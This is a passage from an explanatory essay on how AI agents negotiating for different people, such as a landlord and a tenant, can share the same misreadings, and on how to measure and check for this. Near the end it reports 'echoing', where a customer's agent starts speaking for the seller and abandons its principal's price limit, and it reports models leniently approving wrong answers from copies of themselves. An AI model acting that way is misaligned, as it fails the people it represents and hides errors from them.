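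Identifying the model is harder from agents' messages than from essays, because many messages are short and they often repeat phrases that a person wrote, as Ana's agent did with "rent due biweekly". In *Beyond Via* (2026), where models only polished abstracts for academic papers, classifiers told two models apart with 80 to 90 percent accuracy and four with about 60 percent. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right about half the time from the first word or word fragment alone, but it was reading answers to chat prompts, which ChatGPT often opened with "Certainly", and a rent offer is less likely to start that way. A long negotiation does provide more text to judge.

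### Asking the models

Ana's agent could ask Ben's which model it is. The answer is most useful if Ben's agent has its model's name in its instructions, since what a model learned in training may be out of date. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked models to pick a text's author from a list, and GPT-5 ruled out its own name, reasoning that GPT-5 had not come out yet. An agent may also have instructions not to answer. Asking also carries a risk, because revealing an agent's identity can change how the other one behaves.

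Ana could instead ask her agent whether Ben's messages look like its own writing. Early evidence on this ability, called self-recognition, was mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes three studies. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to recognize their own writing, Laine and colleagues found this ability in only some models, and Davidson and colleagues found that models picked the answer they judged best, regardless of who wrote it.

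Bai and colleagues then tested ten models on one another's texts and found almost no ability to identify the author. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, about the same as random guessing. When asked whether they had written it themselves, they did worse than they would have by always answering no. Up to 97.7 percent of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40 percent of the texts, and their reasoning often associated good writing with those two families.

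Desai and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest models have since become much better at this, at least at identifying the model family. An agent running Fable 5.2 could probably tell that a long enough message came from a Claude model, though not which one. Other current models are less reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol named the right developer for only 59 percent of texts from the three largest developers' models, and it mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic regardless of the text.

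A model may also react to its own writing without being able to report it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five open models answers to the same 20 questions, some written by the model itself and some by the others. Each model was less uncertain about what came next when reading its own text, even when all of them wrote as pirates. For the Llama model they studied most closely, this held even when the text appeared as a user's message, which is how another agent's words would often arrive. The effect was essentially absent in the smallest models and strongest in the largest. Measuring it requires the model's output probabilities, which someone using a commercial agent usually can't see. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models use a different mechanism when asked outright whether a passage is theirs, so an agent's denial doesn't rule out an unreported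 reaction.

### When the answer stays unknown

An imperfect test still helps if Ana combines its result with her earlier estimate of the chance that the two agents run the same model. Suppose she put that chance at 30 percent, and a test of Ben's messages is right 85 percent of the time, whether or not the models match. A result of "same model" raises the chance to 71 percent (0.255/0.36), and a result of "different models" lowers it to 7 percent (0.045/0.64).

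For shared misreadings, though, knowing whether the models match matters less than accounting for the correlation between the agents' errors. If the error rates are those of the sublet example, the error correlation is 0.6 between copies and 0.3 between different models, and the chance of a match is 30 percent, then a reading both agents accept is wrong 5.1 percent of the time. Learning whether the models match would change that figure by less than two percentage points in either direction, which is less than the error Ana would make by treating the agents as independent.

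If she can't easily find out, she should assume that the agents run the same model and give little weight to Ben's agent's confirmation of any term that would be expensive to get wrong. She can have her agent state those terms as exact dates and amounts, which leaves less for either agent to interpret. In a large deal, she could also make it a condition that Ben disclose which model and version his agent runs and tell her if either changes before the deal closes.

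## Measuring how often two copies misread the same thing

The 10 percent error rate and 0.6 error correlation in the sublet example are invented. Someone who deploys an agent can replace them with measured values, using a few hundred messages, the people who wrote them, and access to the model.

### A test with 200 messages

The test messages should be like those the agents will handle, and the tester has to find out what each one meant, usually by asking the sender. Old disputes are a poor source of messages because they include only the misunderstandings that somebody noticed.

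Published tests can supply more ambiguous instructions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should not act, includes instructions to "finalize" something, which can mean saving it or going ahead with the purchase. Others say to "clear" notifications, which can mean archiving, deleting, publishing or resolving them. Each reading leads to a different action, so the tester can tell from the action which reading the agent chose.

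Each agent gets every message in its own role and under its own instructions. "Rent due biweekly" reaches Ana's agent as an instruction from Ana and Ben's agent as an offer from Ana's side. Neither agent sees the other's answer, and each has to turn the message into something concrete, such as a list of payment dates. Ana doesn't have Ben's instructions, but she can write a few plausible briefings for a tenant's agent to test with.

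If an agent asks what the sender meant, the tester should record that separately, because the question would have revealed the ambiguity. Models are inconsistent about asking. In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 acted too readily in one case and asked for too much clarification in another.

The tester then counts the messages each agent misread, the messages both misread, and the messages both misread in the same way. Suppose each agent misreads 20 of 200 messages, including 14 that both misread, and their wrong readings match on all 14.

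| | Ben's agent right | Ben's agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent right | 174 | 6 |
| Ana's agent wrong | 6 | 14 |

The rate of false agreement is 14/200, or 7 percent. Independent errors would have produced about two joint errors (200 × 0.1 × 0.1). Rearranging the earlier formula for joint errors gives

ρ = (0.07 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67

Ben's agent would have exposed only six of the 20 errors that Ana's agent made.

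These estimates are rough because they rest on so few errors. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.2 to 11.4 percent for false agreement and about 0.49 to 0.84 for ρ. Both intervals rule out independence, but halving their width would take about four times as many messages. If a test of the same size found no joint errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent (as a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of messages). A tester can find more errors by choosing ambiguous messages, but the resulting rates no longer describe ordinary traffic, so it makes sense to report the two sets separately.

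Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, the tester should also sample each agent several times per message. The rate of false agreement is then

(1/n) Σₜ Σᵣ aₜ(r) · bₜ(r)

where n is the number of messages, and aₜ(r) and bₜ(r) are the shares of samples in which the two agents give message t the wrong reading r. Take the deposit that Ana wants "by the end of the week", meaning Sunday. In five samples, her agent says Friday three times, Saturday once and Sunday once. Ben's says Friday twice, Saturday once and Sunday twice. The chance that both are wrong is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, but the chance that they agree on the same wrong day is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 28 percent. Extra samples sharpen the estimate for each message. They can't replace extra messages, so the confidence interval still depends mainly on how many messages the test contains.

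### Hard messages or a shared model

Ambiguous messages alone could account for most of the 14 joint errors. Suppose 30 of the 200 messages are ambiguous, and every model has an independent 2/3 chance of misreading each one. Any two agents would then each misread about 20 messages, with about 13 in common (30 × 2/3 × 2/3), whatever models they ran.

The tester can run Ben's instructions on several other models of similar accuracy and compare each one's errors with those of Ana's agent. If these mixed pairs also share about 13 errors, the messages are causing most of the overlap, and rewriting them will help more than changing the model.

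How much depends on this adjustment is clear from the work of Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalyzed the leaderboard answers in which Kim and colleagues had found correlated errors, using a standard model from educational testing. In that model, the chance that a language model answers a question correctly is

Φ(a · θ + d)

where θ is the language model's ability, d reflects how easy the question is, a is how strongly success on it depends on ability, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. When Jo and colleagues treated all questions as equally hard, the models' errors coincided far more than chance would predict. When they let difficulty vary, the excess shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

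One explanation is that the models share little beyond finding the same questions hard. But adjusting for difficulty may also hide real similarity, because the only evidence that a question is hard is that models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation fell to the level of noise, because any question that all the models missed counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement.

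They advise using a varied set of models, deciding on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement to expect, and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. In a second dataset, of 451 mostly open models, they found two clusters that seemed to reflect the models' origins rather than their skills, and concluded that some of the similarity there was real.

False agreement on 7 percent of messages has the same immediate effect on Ana whether the model or the wording causes it. She needs to know the cause when she decides what to change.

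### Copies of one model in Hanabi

Beaumaster and Schrater ran a similar test on recent models using Hanabi, the card game in which they had also planted wrong beliefs. Each of four players follows one of two hidden conventions. Under convention A, a hint about color means "play the newest card it touches" and a hint about rank means "keep these cards". Convention B reverses these meanings.

Beaumaster and Schrater gave five language models the public record of the opening two rounds of 250 games, explained both conventions, and asked which one each player was using. They took four separate answers per game from each model. Three of a player's teammates have to read that player's convention, so they assigned each teammate a separate answer from the same model and counted how often all three were wrong. Because there were only two conventions, whenever all three were wrong, they had also agreed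 on the same wrong answer.

About a quarter of the players had received no hint in those two rounds, so the models had no evidence about those players' conventions. The results for the rest were as follows.

| Model | Single answers correct | All three copies wrong | Expected if errors were independent | Effective number of readers (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
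| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

A single answer was wrong 32 percent of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11 percent with Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16 to 9 percent. If the errors were independent, it would have fallen more than twentyfold. When one GPT-5.4-mini answer misread a player, the other three did too 41 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Opus 5.5. The better model's remaining mistakes were mostly ones it made every time.

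These results imply that a second copy of Opus 5.5 would have exposed at most 22 percent of the first copy's errors, and that ρ between two copies was at least 0.75. That ρ is higher than the 0.6 in the sublet, but the tasks were different.

Difficulty explains much of the overlap here as well. Across all players, including those without hints, three copies of Opus 5.5 were wrong together 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. A statistical model that accounted only for each player's difficulty and each language model's accuracy predicted 11.2 times. Beaumaster and Schrater attribute the remaining factor of 1.66 to Opus 5.5 itself. The factor was 1.37 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1.19 for Sonnet 4.5, and they found no such excess for Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-mini. However, four of the five models are Claude models, so a mistake common to the whole family could have been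 counted as difficulty, which is the problem Jo and colleagues describe.

Most answers about the players without hints were "A", the convention that the prompt listed first, though nothing in the game favored it. Opus 5.5 gave that answer 89 percent of the time. Judging from the averages with and without these players, its three copies were all wrong about more than a third of them, whereas three people tossing coins would all be wrong an eighth of the time. The copies agreed because they filled a gap in the evidence with the same default, much as Ana's and Ben's agents did with "biweekly".

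Beaumaster and Schrater then swapped the definitions, so that "A" named the other convention, and collected 5,000 new answers. The default mostly followed the label rather than the convention, but the shared errors about players with hints remained, and three copies were still worth only 1.08 to 1.51 independent readers. They also gave half of each team's copies the original labels and half the swapped ones. This broke the shared default, but in all 12 comparisons these teams scored worse than they would have with independent errors. The difference was statistically clear in only three.

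More reasoning didn't help either. In a test on 125 games, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer at its highest effort setting. It judged 86.9 percent of players with hints correctly at both settings, and three copies were equivalent to 1.10 readers instead of 1.11. The only clear change was that it gave its default answer, "A", less often for players without hints, in 69 percent of answers instead of 89 percent.

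The experiment differs from the sublet in ways that could matter. The copies were observers on one team, read the same record under nearly the same prompt, and had to pick a convention even without evidence. Ana's and Ben's agents have opposed interests and separate briefings, and either could have asked a question.

### The same pattern in estimates

A Fermi question asks for a quantity that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the guests at a conference drank. In November 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, reported on 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions by 15 open models. They measured each error in orders of magnitude and split it into three parts:

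error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's overall tendency to guess high or low, c is the additional error that all its answers to a given question share, and u is the part that varies from one answer to the next. Averaging the answers of several copies can cancel u, but not μ or c.

For the median model, c accounted for 90.6 percent of the variation in errors. Averaging thirty copies therefore reduced the error of a single copy by only 1.7 percent. If the copies had been unbiased on each question, it would have fallen by 74 to 79 percent. By the usual formula for averages, thirty copies were worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.1 independent ones. (This version of the effective number concerns the size of the average error, while the Hanabi version concerns the chance that everyone is wrong.)

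For any given question, the copies' remaining errors were almost entirely uncorrelated. Different models also shared much of c. Single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. All 15 models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones, but this pattern explained only about 17 percent of c.

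Fortuna and Bertalanič also show that varied answers don't prove independence. In four of the models, they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.4 to 1.0. The spread of the answers grew more than fourfold, but the error of a team of ten changed by about 1 percent at most. A principal who gets different answers by sampling an agent repeatedly therefore can't conclude that a copy would catch its mistakes.

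The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and had extended reasoning switched off. Estimating a quantity also differs from interpreting a message. The result matters mainly because the copies varied around a shared mistake, as they did in Hanabi, even though the tasks are unrelated.

### How far different instructions separate two copies

Most of these experiments gave every copy the same prompt, but agents for different principals always have different prompts. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. Varying the prompt for a single model produced "some diversity in predictions". The models were similar overall, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Ganesh (2025), in *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, points out that two prompts can perform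 about equally well overall and still produce very different answers in individual cases. If the same is true of misreadings, Ana's and Ben's agents could have equal error rates but a lower ρ than two copies with identical instructions.

Two copies may agree less when their instructions set different goals than when only the wording differs. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. They compared the top fifth of each ranking and subtracted the overlap expected from sentence position and length alone. Two runs of GPT-5.4 with the same prompt had an excess overlap of 0.272. When one run used a paraphrased prompt, the excess was 0.248, or 91 percent of the same-prompt figure. In a small pilot, analyzed after the fact, only 39 percent remained when the model was given a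 different goal for its reading.

When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, a rival company's model, used the same prompt, their overlap was 0.203, or 75 percent of GPT-5.4's agreement with itself. In this task, changing the purpose of the reading seems to have reduced the overlap more than changing the model did, and rewording the prompt hardly reduced it at all. Importance has no correct answer, though, so these figures measure shared choices rather than shared errors.

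Fortuna and Bertalanič tried something similar with a team of five different models, giving each its own template for breaking a question into parts. The team's error fell by 4.6 percent and the variation in c fell by about 10 percent, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of prompt changes they had tested.

For the sublet, this suggests that a cowboy persona or a politer tone would do little to keep two agents from making the same mistake. Information relevant to the disputed term could do more. If Ana's briefing had explained why she wanted frequent payments, her agent might have read "biweekly" correctly and noticed when Ben's agent scheduled fortnightly ones. But if Ben's briefing had mentioned that he is paid every second Friday, his agent would have been even surer of the wrong reading.

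A tester can measure the effect of different instructions by running the 200 messages twice, first with the same instructions for both agents and then with each agent's own. If the number of messages both agents misread in the same way falls from 18 to 14, the difference in instructions has removed four shared errors.

### A shared default in buying

Agents can also share habits in how they act on messages they have understood. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and dealt with the businesses' agents. Every model they tested strongly favored the first proposal, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time, and in most cases almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors;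 it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent.

The bias seems to have arisen because the agents took the first acceptable offer and stopped looking. It was not a general preference for whatever came first. When the researchers changed the order of three identical businesses in the search results, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose each about equally often.

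Accepting the fastest reply does the customer no harm when offers are equally good, but it does when a better offer arrives late. If two customers' agents share this default, the loss is hard to see. The customers might take their agents' choice of the same restaurant as a sign of quality, when both agents had only accepted the fastest reply. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But the bias appeared in models from several developers, so a customer could not have avoided it just by choosing another of them.

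### Agents with different principals

No published study appears to have counted how often two agents with different principals and separate instructions misread a message in the same way. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) comes closest. It describes a game in which two agents buy resources from a common supply for private projects that the other can't see. Each agent can send up to five messages before they both buy simultaneously. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing. Yao and colleagues ran 720 games of four rounds, with three models in every possible pairing.

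When the agents' goals conflicted most, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 coordinated better with each other than with copies of themselves, the opposite of what we would expect if copies understood each other better than strangers do. Pairs of GPT-5 mini agents overdrew the supply in 22.7 percent of rounds and pairs of Sonnet agents in 30 percent, but mixed pairs of the two did so in only 10.6 percent. Pairs that included the weakest model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, did less well. When the goals were mostly compatible, GPT-5 mini earned less with Qwen than with a copy of itself.

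Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behavior help agents coordinate when their goals conflict. One possible reason is that copies tend to try to use the same resources, but the results don't establish this. They also don't show how often two agents made the same mistake. A language model labeled the conversations for the opposite problem, agents understanding the situation differently, and marked it in 21.4 percent of rounds.

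Some of the agents in this game also deferred to early proposals. In the first round of games with fixed projects, agents followed 20.4 percent of explicit proposals exactly, although most such proposals came before either side had shared any information. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44 percent of proposals overall and GPT-5 mini 21 percent. An agent that defers to a proposal may never interpret the terms itself, and counting agreements would not separate such cases from those in which two agents independently reached the same interpretation.

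*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 456 records of communication failures between agents, but it has no category for agents that agree on a wrong interpretation. In 98 of the records, the agents interpreted the task or its terms differently. Some cases of shared misreading may be among the 156 in which agents accepted weak reasoning or made poor use of strong evidence.

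The claim that Ana's and Ben's agents would share most of their misreadings is therefore an inference from copies that worked on the same side, usually under the same prompt. The inference is reasonable because separate samples from one model repeated each other's mistakes in two very different tasks, and neither more reasoning nor more randomness did much to prevent this. The size of the effect between opposed agents is much less certain, since their different goals and private facts could lead them to read the same thing differently, and nobody has measured by how much.

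Researchers could test this directly by planting terms with known meanings in a set of negotiations and having each agent privately write down its interpretation of each term before it replies. They would keep both briefings fixed and change only the model behind one agent. They could then count identical wrong readings in same-model pairs and in mixed pairs of similar accuracy, including those in deals that closed without signs of trouble.

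## Asking the agents to check each other

Ana's and Ben's agents are already exchanging messages, so the easiest safeguard is to have them check the terms with each other before they close the deal. How much this helps depends on the error. A second look will often catch slips that a model makes on one attempt and not on the next, such as dropping a digit from an account number. Checking can also help when one agent has a fact the other lacks. If Ana's agent proposes payments on Thursdays and Ben's employer pays him on Fridays, Ben's agent can object because its briefing includes his payday. But if both agents misread "biweekly" as every two weeks, each will approve the other's answer.

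### Reading the terms back

To find a misreading of a deal's terms, two agents have to restate the terms in a form that would differ under another meaning. Repeating the words, as pilots do with a controller's instructions, only shows that they arrived intact, not that an ambiguous word such as "biweekly" was understood correctly. The agents could instead state the amount of each payment. If the rent is €900 a month, or €10,800 a year, payments every two weeks would be about €415 each, and payments twice a week about €104.

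| What Ana's agent asks | What the answer shows | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that rent is due biweekly? | Ben's agent accepts the word | No |
| What does "biweekly" mean here? | Ben's agent reads it as every two weeks | Not to Ana's agent, which reads it the same way |
| On which dates will Ben pay, and how much each time? | €415 on January 8, January 22 and February 5 | Not to Ana's agent, but Ana will see it if she gets the schedule |

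Ana's agent has to show her the actual payment dates. If it reports only that Ben has agreed to pay biweekly, she will assume the word means what she means by it and approve. Ben should see the schedule too, since he may have understood something different.

Asking for dates can also reveal facts that only one side has. Ben's agent can compare the schedule with its briefing and may find that Ben will be traveling on January 22 and can't make a transfer. Sharing a model doesn't prevent this, because the information comes from Ben.

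Researchers don't seem to have tested read-back between agents for different people. The nearest evidence on asking "do you agree?" comes from *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), in which pairs of models discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Each model labeled how far it agreed with the message it was answering. Without any instruction about tone, copies of GPT-5.6 Terra strongly agreed with 87 percent of each other's messages, compared with 67 percent in pairs of models from different developers. The questions have no right answers, so the copies weren't necessarily wrong to agree. Still, Ana learns little from a "yes" she would probably have received anyway.

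### Asking for faults

Ana's agent could ask Ben's to look for problems instead. Qian tried something similar by telling the models to stress-test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason. Strong agreement between the Terra copies fell to 17 percent, but most of their replies moved only as far as "leaning agree". A separate grading model judged that more than a quarter of those "leaning agree" replies still expressed strong agreement. The copies leaned toward disagreement in 12 percent of replies, and the mixed pairs in 44 percent. Some of that gap may exist because the other two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, disagree more with everyone. Criticism rarely changed an answer. In every pairing, models ended with the option they had started with at least 92 percent of the time.

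Copies of a model also tend to check each other leniently on questions that have a right answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models are biased toward accepting wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from checks across families. Even among 108 pairings of models from different families, checking helped less when the two models' solutions were more alike.

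The wording of the request probably matters. If Ana's agent asks for "any mistakes", Ben's agent will compare the offer with its own reading and find none. Ana's agent would do better to ask for a list of every term that a reasonable person could read in two ways, with both readings. A model that takes "biweekly" to mean every two weeks by default almost certainly has the other meaning in its training data, and this request prompts the model to mention it. Ana's agent then has to ask Ana which she meant. The request won't reveal a meaning that the model has never encountered, such as a private understanding between Ana and her previous tenants. It may also produce so many harmless ambiguities that Ana stops reading the list.

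### Arguing over several rounds

In a debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, gave an early formal account of how this can reinforce a shared misconception. They suppose that a model infers an underlying meaning θ from the message x and from the replies z₁ to zₙ that it has read:

P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

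An agent that treats each reply as fresh evidence becomes more confident in any meaning the reply fits. Suppose Ana's agent is 95 percent sure that Ana means every two weeks by "biweekly", which is odds of 19 to 1. It then reads a reply from Ben's agent that it considers nine times as likely under that meaning as under the other, so its odds rise to 171 to 1, or 99.4 percent. But if Ben's agent would have replied the same way whatever Ana meant, the reply is not evidence about her meaning, and the odds should have stayed at 19 to 1.

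Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical copies grows, the chance that another round of debate changes the meaning they favor approaches zero. They also prove that the more agents share a misconception, the less accurate the debate is on average. They define a misconception as a wrong meaning that seems to the model to fit better than the right one in more than half of the cases where the right one applies. The result about copies concerns very large groups, so it doesn't strictly apply to two agents, but the double-counting in the formula happens after only one reply.

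Debate did better in their experiments than these theorems might suggest. They had six copies of a model debate for ten rounds, and tested this with four models on four sets of questions. Debate scored higher than a single copy in 15 of the 16 comparisons, though usually by five percentage points or less, and a single copy is an easy baseline for six copies to beat. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that they did not consistently outperform simpler ways of using one agent, even when the debates used more computation.

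An average score also hides the answers that debate makes worse. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted changes in both directions. Three copies of a model answered a multiple-choice question separately and then debated for three rounds. In 6,525 debates among open models, a wrong majority became right 804 times and a right majority became wrong 251 times. Keeping the original answers would therefore have lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. The balance varied by model, as some of their results on one set of questions show:

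| Model | Right majorities that became wrong | Wrong majorities that became right |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 6 of 152 (4%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 9 of 754 (1%) | 7 of 212 (3%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 43 of 1,384 (3%) | 78 of 488 (16%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning effort | 33 of 1,491 (2%) | 49 of 402 (12%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87 of 472 (18%) | 42 of 344 (12%) |

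Debate corrected at most about one in six of these wrong majorities. A group with a wrong majority can still include one copy that had the right answer from the start, and some of the corrections probably began with that copy. When two agents both misread a term, neither has the right answer to offer.

Li and colleagues also had each copy reconsider its answer alone. Across 12 settings, this was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate, largely because the copies tied more often instead of settling on one answer. When ties received partial credit, reconsidering alone ranged from 1.6 points worse than debate to 0.4 points better.

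For Ana and Ben, settling on one answer can be harmful, because a disagreement between their agents may be the only warning they get. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied what an agent does when it and a copy have given different answers. They compared how often it adopts the other's answer (its peer's) with how often it keeps its own:

P(adopts peer's) − P(keeps own) = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / B

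Here b_peer and b_own are the agent's existing support for each answer, w_peer and w_own are the weights it gives the answers because of who wrote them, and B is its total support for all answers after the update. When both agents are copies of the same model, neither answer should have an advantage on average, so the b terms should cancel. Any remaining gap comes from the labels "yours" and "the other agent's".

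Choi and colleagues measured the effect of the labels by running debates with and without them, using five models and four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations the labels pushed agents toward the peer's answer, and in the other two toward their own. The largest effect was for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. With labels, it adopted the peer's answer 80 percent of the time and kept its own 19 percent. Without them, the figures were 51 and 49 percent. With the labels removed, it gave up a right answer for a wrong one 64 percent less often, but made useful corrections only 15 percent less often. These were fairly small models, and newer ones may defer less.

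Suppose Ana wants the deposit "by the end of the week," meaning Sunday. Her agent understands this correctly, but Ben's agent thinks she means Friday. If the agents discuss it and hers defers, they settle on the wrong day and their disagreement is no longer visible. They can avoid this if each writes down its reading before seeing the other's and they send any mismatch to Ana. Hiding which agent wrote what is harder in a negotiation, because an agent has to know which offers are its own. It could still compare two unlabeled readings of a single term.

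### Running the same agent again

Ana can check without Ben's help by giving her own agent the same message several times. If Ben's agent runs the same model, she learns much of what she would from asking it to confirm, except for anything that depends on Ben's briefing.

Repeated sampling exposes slips and terms that the model interprets inconsistently. Take the model from the earlier example, which always misreads 3 percent of messages and gets another 14 percent wrong half the time. If Ana samples it five times, the answers will differ on about 13 percent of messages, and she can check those herself. All five will be wrong on 3.4 percent of messages (0.03 + 0.14/32). More samples would bring that figure closer to 3 percent but never below it.

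*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls the errors that remain "self-consistent". An error is self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all have the same meaning as the wrong answer the model gives when it always chooses the most likely next word. "Biweekly" could easily produce such an error. Ana might see "every two weeks" fifteen times and feel surer of the deal, although the samples show only what the model usually says.

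### Errors that conversation adds

Every extra check lengthens the conversation, and agents in long conversations sometimes lose track of whom they represent. In *Echoing*, a 2025 Salesforce study, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents, mostly between a customer's agent and a seller's. They found that one agent, more often the customer's, sometimes began to speak as if it were the other, which they call echoing.

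In one booking, a hotel's agent offered a room with late checkout for $160 a night. The customer's agent replied, "I've saved that offer for you," repeated the terms and asked whether it could help with anything else. The customer's limit is $150 in the instructions that Shekkizhar and colleagues print for this task. The customer's agent had taken on the hotel's role but still repeated the terms correctly, so an accurate summary doesn't show that an agent is still acting for its principal. This confusion doesn't always hurt the customer. In a car sale, the dealer's agent wanted $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent, now talking like a salesman, offered to include the camera for a total of $35,000, and the dealer's agent accepted.

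Echoing occurred in 5 to 70 percent of sales conversations, depending on the model, and began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for it only in the 93 percent of conversations that ended in a completed deal, so a completed deal did not show that both agents had kept to their roles. Models with reasoning echoed almost as often as models without it (33 versus 38 percent).

Requiring each agent to state its role in every message reduced the rate to 9 percent. That test left out Google's Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate, so the 9 percent isn't directly comparable with the overall figures. The rates also depend on which model is used to detect echoing. On one sample, GPT-4o found it in 28 percent of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46 percent. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier and was not designed to test whether copies echo each other more than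 other pairs do. For Ana and Ben, the results are a reason to keep checks short and do them early.

Interaction can also magnify a model's preferences. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups of copies of a model playing a naming game. In each meeting, two agents each chose one of two words, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. Nearly all the groups eventually settled on one word.

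In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the preference single copies started with, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. The outcome became more predictable as groups grew. Single copies of GPT-4o were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs, groups of 100 in 98 percent, and groups of 1,000 every time. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes collective bias in more realistic tasks, including investment recommendations, and predicts that this bias appears once the models' tendency to conform passes a threshold. The threshold depends on their initial bias and the randomness of their answers.

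Only part of this applies to two agents. For instance, Llama 3.1's preference for "straight" over "gay" reversed only in groups of six or more. According to Flint and colleagues, small groups mostly follow their initial preferences and early luck. But even two copies of Llama always settled on the same word when choosing between "short" and "tall".

A simple calculation shows how a pair can magnify a preference. Suppose each agent independently chooses a reading with probability p, and both choose again until they match. They will end up on that reading with probability

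p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If p is 70 percent, the result is 84 percent. Two agents that discuss every disagreement until they agree could similarly end up with the model's usual reading more often than a single answer would. This does no harm in the naming game, where either word will do, but Ana loses money if the usual reading isn't hers.

### Where a second pass finds errors

Cross-checking works best when the copies' mistakes vary and the question contains everything needed to answer it correctly. On Estornell and Liu's arithmetic problems, debate among six copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy from 53 to 88 percent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, debate raised the same model's accuracy only from 61 to 63 percent.

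A newer model, gpt-oss-20b, shows a similar contrast. At low reasoning effort, panels of its copies corrected 16 percent of wrong majorities on the general questions in Li and colleagues' study. On hard mathematics problems, they corrected 20 of 61 wrong majorities, or 33 percent, and lost only 7 of 1,155 right ones. Another 108 panels started without a majority, and at least 58 of those ended with the right answer. Debate also produced 50 more correct answers than having each copy reconsider alone, so the copies benefited from seeing each other's work.

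Recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) finds that a model typically does better when it chooses among several of its own answers than when it answers once. A copy can also check a calculation by repeating its steps, and it may not make the same mistake at the same step.

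Estornell and Liu used this by having a model list and then correct the errors and misconceptions in each answer. They also used two methods to select which answers the copies saw. Together, these changes raised GPT-3.5's score after debate from 74 to 79 percent on school-level questions and from 63 to 69 percent on TruthfulQA. Explicitly searching for faults may therefore help even with some misconceptions, as long as the model has the knowledge to recognize them.

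Such a search can't recover what Ana meant by "biweekly", but Ben's agent could still catch mistakes in the deal's ordinary calculation and copying. It could notice that Ana's agent had divided the annual rent into 24 payments instead of 26, charged a full month to a tenant who moves in on the eighth, or left the deposit out of the total.

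## Adding a check from outside the pair

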